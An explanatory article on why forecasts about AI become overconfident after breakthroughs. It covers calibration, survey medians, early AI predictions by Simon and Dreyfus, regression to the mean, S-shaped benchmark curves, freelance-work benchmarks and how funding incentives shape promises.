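# Overconfident forecasts about AI after major breakthroughs: causes, measurement and correction

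## What makes a forecast about AI overconfident

A forecaster is overconfident when they are more certain than their accuracy justifies. After a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI), researchers, companies and commentators can be too sure that the new technique will soon do something, or too sure that it won't. Some predict too much progress, while others claim a limit that the next system passes within months. Distinguishing overconfidence from bad luck, or from an unpopular opinion that turns out to be right, requires a forecast precise enough to check and some record of the forecaster's earlier ones.

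Many bold claims are too vague to check. On 25 November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) of feeling for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Two days earlier, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that specialists had long seen VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for the far more famous P ≠ NP.

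Nobody can mark that sentence right or wrong, because it gives no date or probability and doesn't say whether an AI must find the proof alone or may have help from people. It also sets no standard for what counts as a proof, and the choice of standard can move the date by years. When Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas themselves, probably years later. A forecast that accepts a Lean check also needs a rule for confirming that the theorem was translated into Lean correctly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, pointed out that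 a wrong translation may lead the program to verify a different theorem from the intended one.

A checkable version of the claim, with invented numbers, might read: "There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2028 someone, with or without AI, publishes a proof of P ≠ NP that passes Lean, and three named specialists agree that it states the right theorem." Forecasters fix such rules in advance and call them resolution criteria. One reader of Aaronson's blog made a partly specified forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, betting another reader that someone would resolve it by the end of 2027. The bet had a task and a date, but the stake was a penny, so it is weak evidence of how sure either of them was.

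AI forecasters often define their target by a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. A forecast of "a score of 90% by December" is easy to check. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, so a forecast that looks further ahead has to describe its target in words. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, did this for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They thought it would more likely than not arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress down much. This forecast is bold, but it has a target, a date, a rough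 probability and a stated condition. Its target is harder to check than a benchmark score because somebody will have to judge what a company would prefer.

### Three ways of being too sure

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for different things, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted them into three.

Overestimation means rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. The leaders of AI companies have mildly overestimated what their industry would deliver. Benjamin Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that anyone who took each of the leaders' six-month promises to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

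Overplacement means wrongly rating oneself above others, like a student who thinks she got the best score in the class when half the class did better. Gasarch quotes a commenter, an algebraic geometer, who suggested that theorems an AI can produce were perhaps never very demanding, and added that algebraic geometry still needs real creativity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automated. The most common answers, 91 in total, fell under "Computer and Mathematical", the respondents' own line of work. This may be overplacement on a larger scale, or it may be that people know the difficulties of their own job best, and we can't tell which until we see the order in which machines take over the jobs.

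Overprecision means being too sure of a number. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer to a question such as how long the Nile is. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. An AI example comes from Gasarch, whose forecasts for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were wrong in both directions. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In 2006 Gasarch thought that someone would prove it by 2011, and nobody did. In January 2026 Gasarch thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but an AI proof came seven months later, well before that range began.

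Overprecision is the most stubborn of the three in the experiments that Moore and Healy reviewed. Overestimation comes and goes with the difficulty of the task, and their explanation for this needs no vanity. Suppose that someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, finds it brutal, and comes out feeling that the score was 1. Gut feelings are unreliable, so a sensible person settles on something in between:

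guess = α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (score suggested by the gut feeling)

Here α is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the person trusts the feeling less. With α at one half, the guess is 3. If the true score was 1, the person has overestimated it. After an easy quiz with a true score of 9, the same rule gives 7, an underestimate. Moore and Healy built the model for quiz takers, so it applies to technology only by analogy. If the analogy holds, even a sensible forecaster will promise too much for problems that turn out to be hard for a new technique and too little for problems that turn out to be easy, so we can infer little about a forecaster from one error in either direction.

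### Calibration

A series of forecasts with stated probabilities can reveal overconfidence. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims about AI, each at 90%, and seven come true. A well-calibrated forecaster would get about nine right on average, but would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time through bad luck. If only seventy of a hundred such claims came true, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

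The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton that when political experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

The calculation above assumes that the ten claims are independent, but claims about AI rarely are. If progress speeds up, ten cautious forecasts about ten benchmarks fail together, which is in effect a single mistake. The most ambitious forecasts concern events that can happen only once. Sarma and colleagues accordingly list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since there are too few to show whose 90% forecasts to trust.

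Superforecasters are people with top results in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Their long record is good evidence of skill with probabilities, but weaker evidence of judgement about AI. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* singled out the top 2% of forecasters, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that teams of these forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Others have since joined the pool through strong results on a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

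### Why a median of 2030 is not a promise

Forecasts about AI often reach the public as a single year, usually a median. For one person, the median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, and for a group, it is the middle answer.

Many of these dates concern human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues, who call it "high-level machine intelligence", define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. Other surveys use different definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* asks only about cognitive tasks, which excludes plumbing and surgery. The median forecast in the project's 2025 survey was 2030, calculated as the median of the forecasters' individual medians.

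A forecaster whose median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2030 thinks it is as likely as not to arrive later, or never. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, that is an outcome to which the forecaster gave even odds. The group's median of 2030 is an even weaker prediction, because about half of its members had later medians. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that 90% of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2040.

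Reporting only the median can make a forecast look more certain than it is. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports spring 2026 forecasts of when most members of the institute's expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly a system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so even a 26-year range covers only half of the probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, which makes the overall chance by 2050 about 40% (half of 80%) rather than 50%.

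Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift the median forecast by more than most news does. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave others fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put even odds on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, the second within 34. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Quoting "2047" as what AI researchers believe therefore overstates how precise their views are.

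In the same survey, from autumn 2023, researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. That was only about three years after the survey, so the median forecast was far off. How badly this reflects on the researchers' calibration depends on how much probability they had placed on the first three years.

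### Boldness and the word "never"

A bold forecast, meaning one that few other people share, is not necessarily right or overconfident. If a researcher gives a 30% chance that AI will prove a certain theorem by the end of next year, while her colleagues give 2%, the lack of a proof by then would be only weak evidence against her forecast. That outcome is just 1.4 times as likely under her colleagues' forecast as under hers (98% against 70%), whereas a proof is 15 times as likely under hers as under theirs. But if she made ten separate 30% forecasts and none came true, that would suggest she was overconfident, since a calibrated forecaster would have such a run less than 3% of the time.

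Flat statements are especially overconfident. "AI will do this next year" puts nearly all the probability on twelve months. "AI will never do this" sounds more cautious but is a stronger claim, because it puts no probability on any year. It is also safer for the forecaster, because it has no deadline that could pass and prove it wrong.

Mathematicians have recently underestimated how soon hard problems would be solved. One old conjecture holds that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length, and it had been proved for runs of three. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch recalls thinking that someone might prove it for runs of four but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI then published a proof for every length. In June 2026, his co-blogger Lance Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's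 *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that there was a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes solution came three months later and the Riemann hypothesis in November. By then, Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

On P versus NP, however, Fortnow has not changed his mind. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted eight days after Aaronson's remark about a proof being near, contains the opposite forecast: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Fortnow's reasons are that a proof must rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and that nobody has a good approach. A commenter on the June post had already countered the first reason by pointing out that the classic proof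 that no program can decide whether any given program will ever halt also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and is simple. Another commenter replied that ruling out only the fast ones is much harder. A reader of the December post objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow's confidence would require knowing what people could not do in centuries.

Fortnow may still be right, and the lack of any approach is a serious reason for doubt. But that lack supports a low probability better than it supports "won't", particularly from someone who has just seen a similar judgement fail. Aaronson's "not far" has the same problem in the opposite direction. If one had written 5% by 2030 and the other 60%, readers could eventually learn something about both.

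### Who gains from a bold forecast

People who forecast AI face different consequences for being wrong. Superforecasters earn their title through accuracy, but companies, researchers and commentators have other incentives. Companies have products to sell and money to raise, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a suspicion in *The Economist* that marketing is behind some of the boldest predictions. Researchers depend on citations, grants and the regard of colleagues, and have an interest in their own field being important. Commentators need an audience, and Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do.

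These rewards suggest where to expect exaggeration, but they cannot show that a particular forecast is wrong. In Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress, the company leaders, who had the most to gain from exaggerating, overestimated progress only slightly. The superforecasters underestimated it by more than the AI experts did.

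## How one success becomes a prediction about many other tasks

Even forecasters with nothing to sell can promise too much after a breakthrough, because it is tempting to generalize from one success. When a technique solves a task that people find hard, observers take that task as a sign of general intelligence. They assume that the remaining tasks are of the same kind and can be solved with more of the same work, then use the speed of the recent success to estimate when that will happen. Some of the founders of AI made all of these inferences, any of which can be wrong.

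### Chess and the early forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of those founders, said that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these predictions with what programs had done.

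Early programs had real successes. The Logic Theorist, written by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. Another program played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board, and a third played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958 Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the power needed to fulfil the predictions about mathematics and music. Their chess program still had bugs then, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

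Some successes were also smaller than they looked. One reviewer praised a geometry program for a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD. The program's author wrote in 1960 that almost no expert would still deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine had done so by 1963.

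Chess mattered so much because many young AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Yet plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, according to the same history. When IBM's Deep Blue finally beat the world champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline, general intelligence did not follow. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", observed in a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* that grandmaster-level programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding". So even if Simon had been right about chess in 1967, the inference from chess to general intelligence would still have been wrong.

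The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about dates. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if someone built one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He worried about the number of neurons in the brain, but expected electronic parts to become perhaps a million times faster than neurons. He also noted that computers had already simulated intelligence with "some limited success".

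In 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Good's account shows how limited the perceptron's success was. Good had heard "a rumour that it could distinguish squares from circles", and its inventor seemed to have withdrawn all the theorems about it.

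By 1962 Good had a more definite route and a date, 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. This reasoning treats intelligence as a single scale and assumes that spending more moves a machine up it. In 1970 he expected a machine far surpassing every human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years.

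In a 1967 passage, Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, generalized from a few successes to almost all intellectual tasks. He listed machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language, and concluded that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

### How optimistic the field really was

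Muehlhauser traced many of these quotations to their original texts. He concluded that hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Minsky, for example, denied making the most extreme forecast attributed to him, which appeared in a 1970 magazine article.

The best-known example is Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon explained that people and machines would divide the work by comparative advantage, with each doing what it is relatively best at. People would keep their greatest advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was describing anything like HLMI.

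That context softens Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about technology. People can keep jobs where they have a comparative advantage, even if machines are better at everything. But Simon also wrote that machines would be technically capable of the work by 1980, and they were nowhere near capable of it by then.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has been cited as both an optimist and a sceptic about AI, and any one of his remarks alone would misrepresent his views. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics, because he said that same year that attempts to simulate thought had had only "qualified success", and in 1963 called the prospect of machines taking over "a long way in the future".

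Other experts were unimpressed from the start. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In 1972, in the earliest known survey of experts, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines to reach adult human intelligence. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. Simon and Minsky were therefore more hopeful than most of their colleagues, at least by 1972. We can't tell how the same people would have answered in 1957, before the disappointments.

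### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus found the same history in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition: researchers had a dramatic early success and then got stuck, although pattern recognition was difficult from the start. In machine translation, they quickly built dictionaries that converted words one at a time. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that the early researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones". This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by seeing an unrepresentative sample of cases. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so a high rate of early success is a poor guide to how quickly they will solve the rest.

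Bar-Hillel called the resulting mistake the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus, quoted by Mitchell, defined it as the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on a single path to AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that, by this standard, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into separate areas instead of placing it on a continuum. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers, but could make only limited progress with chess, Go and the harder parts of mathematics. He considered everyday language, riddles and distorted patterns "totally intractable" for them. He concluded that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

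AI has since crossed that boundary almost everywhere. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed Dreyfus's four fields and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that exception hard to defend.

Muehlhauser nevertheless finds Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct and impressive in hindsight, and notes that "digital computer" in the report often means a computer programmed with the methods of the day. This defends Dreyfus only in part, because he also wrote that major advances "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Dreyfus had seen what was missing, and quoted with approval Shannon's description of a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description, but Dreyfus did not foresee that ordinary digital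 computers could run them.

Dreyfus's contemporaries in AI answered him with scorn. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus still claimed there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI", just as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was beginning to succeed. Dreyfus had good grounds for saying that early success didn't guarantee later success, but this didn't show that later success would never come.

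Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) presented five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including Dreyfus and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. They found that experts were generally overconfident, whatever they predicted. Five famous cases are a small and unusual sample, but these two show overconfidence in both optimistic and pessimistic predictions about AI.

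### Mitchell's four fallacies

The first-step fallacy is the first of four fallacies that Mitchell, a computer scientist, listed in 2021 to explain why AI keeps disappointing people. We can now check them against five more years of progress.

Mitchell's version of the first-step fallacy is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as first steps towards something much broader. Deep Blue led to little outside chess, but OpenAI's later models write software and have solved famous problems in mathematics. People reasoned in much the same way about Deep Blue and GPT-3, and their prediction turned out far better for GPT-3, so the inference is unreliable but does not always fail.

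Another fallacy is to assume that a task is as easy or hard for machines as it is for people. Mitchell's opening example was the self-driving car, which several companies had promised for 2020 and none had delivered. The cars came later than promised, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), they had reached mass-scale deployment by 2026, while other robots still struggled in unstructured surroundings. Mitchell's warning has held up well, since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem before it could reliably tidy a house.

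Mitchell also warns of "wishful mnemonics", a phrase the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for names that assume what a researcher still has to show. McDermott advised anyone who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Benchmark names can mislead in the same way. When a system beats people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists report that computers read better than people, though the system may have exploited statistical shortcuts in the questions. McDermott's advice remains good whatever AI can do, because it concerns what a score is evidence for.

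The remaining fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and doubts that anyone can separate a pure intelligence from them. Systems without bodies now do research-level mathematics, so even if this argument may be true of people, forecasters can't use it to rule out AI doing purely intellectual work. The argument is stronger for work that involves handling physical objects.

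### Regression to the mean

Dreyfus and the optimists disagreed, in effect, about how well success on one task predicts success on another. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when results on the two tasks are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. If results on both tasks have the same average and spread, the best simple forecast is:

E[next] = mean + r(observed − mean)

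The result to expect on the next task is the average for all the techniques researchers have tried, plus r times the difference between the result that made the news and that average. Here r is the correlation between techniques' results on one task and their results on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new techniques improve on the previous best by 5 percentage points on average, and one has just achieved 45. If r is 0.3, we should expect 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 points on the next task. If r is 0.8, we should expect 37. A forecaster who expects another 45 is assuming that r is 1.

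This pull back towards the average is called regression to the mean. It occurs because the winning technique succeeded partly through luck, including the luck of suiting that particular task. Suppose that 20 research groups try techniques that are all equally good, and that chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 20 will typically beat the average by about 19 points, and people may call it a breakthrough, but its expected advantage on a new task is zero.

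A technique that has succeeded on many tasks deserves more trust. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, and we know the technique's average result on n of them, we should replace r in the formula with:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.3, this gives 0.68 for five tasks. A technique that gained an average of 45 points across five different tasks should gain about 32 on the next one, nearly twice the forecast based on a single success. Forecasters today can look at one model's results across many kinds of work, whereas Simon in 1957 had a few programs, each built for its own kind of problem. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the model of that name, released in November 2026, came first on tests of computer use, simulated robotics, freelance projects, difficult academic questions and chart reading. It is hard to attribute results this broad to luck on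 one test.

Adjusting a forecast for regression to the mean can also cause errors if what looks like luck is a lasting change. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older, slower trend. He often forecast halfway between the two, which is an r of 0.5 in the formula. This was reasonable given what was known then, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

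### Slow starts and S-shaped curves

Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He says forecasts like this were too slow partly because he also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then levelling off. One way to straighten the curve is to use odds, the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. A score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, and doubling them gives 4 to 98, or about 4%. A score of 10% has odds of 10 to 90, and doubling them gives 20 to 90, or about 18%. Doubling the odds at 50% raises the score to 67%.

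The table shows an invented benchmark on which the odds double every six months. The last column continues the gain of the first six months in a straight line.

| Time since the first score | Score if the odds keep doubling | Score on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% | 6% |
| 2 years | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 57% | 14% |
| 4 years | 84% | 17% |

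The two forecasts are nearly identical for the first year, but by the third, the straight line is more than 40 points too low. Shannon described a similar mistake in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative".

Extending a straight line causes the opposite error higher up the curve. On the same benchmark, the score rises from 57% to 72% in six months, and continuing that line would put it above 100% within another year. If the odds instead keep growing at the same percentage rate, the score reaches 91%. A low score may not be followed by a steep climb, because the odds may stop growing. If the last tasks on a test are of a different kind from the others, as Bar-Hillel found in translation, even a curve fitted to the odds will be too optimistic.

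### From benchmarks to paid work

The biggest leap in many forecasts is from a high test score to the ability to do somebody's job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured that gap with 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. The projects had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average and were worth more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compared each AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

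When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects. At the time, AI systems scored near the top of many knowledge tests and performed near human level on some short professional tasks, such as writing and web search. Forecasting the automation of remote work from those scores would have put it far too early.

The opposite mistake followed in mid-2026, when HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved", with the best agents still below 5% after six months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July, put the previous best at 4.17% and the new best at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and between 17.9% and 21.3% for the other models in its comparison.

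Extrapolating the odds instead of the percentages removes only a small part of this surprise. A straight line through 2.5% at launch and 4.17% six months later would have given about 6% for November, and steady growth in the odds about 7.5%. Both are far below 41.3%, so progress must have sped up. Better working conditions probably helped too. By July the evaluators were giving agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised drafts. The rise therefore reflects both the models and the conditions they worked under.

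The Center for AI Safety found that AI did not succeed less often on projects that had taken professionals longer. One might expect more failures on long projects because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. But AI still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while it finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. These results fit Mitchell's warning about judging difficulty by human standards, and they make it risky to use how long jobs take people to forecast which ones AI will be able to do next.

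A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, since the index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client and work whose results take time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

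## How the need for investment shapes forecasts

Forecasters can make all the mistakes described so far in good faith, but those who need money to develop a technique have a further reason to be bold. A new technique rarely earns anything at first, so somebody has to fund years of work on the basis of what it might do later. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call expectations crucial to the momentum of such ventures, especially before a product reaches the market, when its value is still undemonstrated but investment has to continue. A forecast at that stage helps to fund the work, and the forecaster usually knows this.

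### The promise cycle

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. The cycle begins with a vague picture of a possible future, such as computers that advise doctors. If enough people like it, a ministry or a company asks what exactly the machine would have to do and pays researchers to build it. The researchers then have a protected space, where they can work for a while without showing a profit. But they also have to deliver what they described, and the official who approved the budget has to defend it. When the money runs low, the researchers and the official both need to justify another round of funding, and the easiest way to do that is to make a new promise.

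With each round of funding, researchers may promise something closer to what they can do, since a funder who has already paid for a vague promise is likely to ask for something more specific. But the gap doesn't always close. Van Lente and others have turned the study of such promises into a small field, which *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced to readers of a management journal.

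The cycle can run without anyone lying, and investors' belief in a forecast can even help make it true. For example, a company that persuades investors that larger AI models will be better can then afford to train those models.

### Cuts, a boom and more cuts

By the early 1970s, governments had been funding AI research for more than a decade on the basis of its founders' promises. The US government had cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the whole field for the British research council and concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

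DARPA, the research agency of the US military, also cut its AI funding around that time, though for a different reason. A new law required the agency to fund work with a military purpose instead of basic research. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser, the promise of important applications kept total funding up through the 1970s, despite the new law and the Lighthill report. So researchers could still attract money by promising useful programs for narrow jobs, but promising general intelligence now hurt their chances.

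Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was difficult to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He had little to gain from saying that researchers exaggerated more, rather than less, when funders lost faith.

Funders wanted a narrow kind of program called an expert system, which applies rules gathered from human specialists. The first commercially successful one, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders. Digital's savings from R1 had reached about $40 million a year by 1986. Two years later Digital was using 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont was using 100 and developing 500 more.

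DuPont's systems saved it an estimated $10 million a year. If all of that came from the 100 in use, each saved about $100,000 on average, or one four-hundredth of what R1 saved Digital. DuPont's systems may have been much cheaper to build, so they could still have been good investments. Nearly every major American corporation set up an AI group in these years, but anyone who took R1's savings as typical of expert systems was ignoring regression to the mean.

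In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, to keep the country competitive. In Britain, the Alvey report led the government to restore the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. This is van Lente's cycle on an international scale, because Japan's promise alone created requirements for other countries. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

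Muehlhauser concludes that most of the hype of the 1980s concerned expert systems, which were narrow commercial products. The collection of forecasts he studied contains only three published predictions of anything like HLMI between 1971 and 1992, and none has much to do with expert systems. The need for investment did not lead people to forecast human-level machines when their customers wanted help with narrow tasks such as order forms.

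Several senior AI researchers tried to restrain the boom. Minsky and Roger Schank argued in 1984 that the new systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. At a panel discussion that year, Drew McDermott warned that expectations might be too high and that the result could be an "AI Winter". They gave these warnings even though they stood to gain from the boom, perhaps because they remembered the previous one.

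The winter came when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and DARPA cut its AI programmes soon afterwards. Companies found that large collections of rules were expensive to maintain. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without producing the intelligent computers its rivals had feared. The episode fits the promise cycle well, but we can't tell from it how much of the exaggeration came from the need for money and how much from honest extrapolation after R1. Winston's remark is direct testimony about motive, but it comes from only one person.

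### A small model of the incentive

A simple model shows how large an exaggeration to expect from a speaker who gains by sounding confident. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A speaker believes that a forecast has probability p of coming true and tells investors that the probability is q. The speaker gains V for each unit of stated probability, and pays a cost for exaggerating that grows with the square of the exaggeration:

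payoff = Vq − c(q − p)²

The square means that small exaggerations cost almost nothing, while large ones damage the speaker's reputation badly. The payoff is highest where one more point of confidence gains exactly as much as it costs, which is where V = 2c(q − p). The best statement is therefore:

q = p + V/(2c)

If p is 50%, V is $4 million and c is $10 million, V/(2c) is 0.2, so the speaker says 70%. The extra 20 points bring in $800,000 and cost $400,000. An exaggeration of 40 points would bring in $1.6 million but also cost $1.6 million, leaving no profit. Halving the cost of exaggerating, so that c is $5 million, raises the most profitable forecast to 90%. If c halves again, the formula gives 130%, so the speaker claims to be certain.

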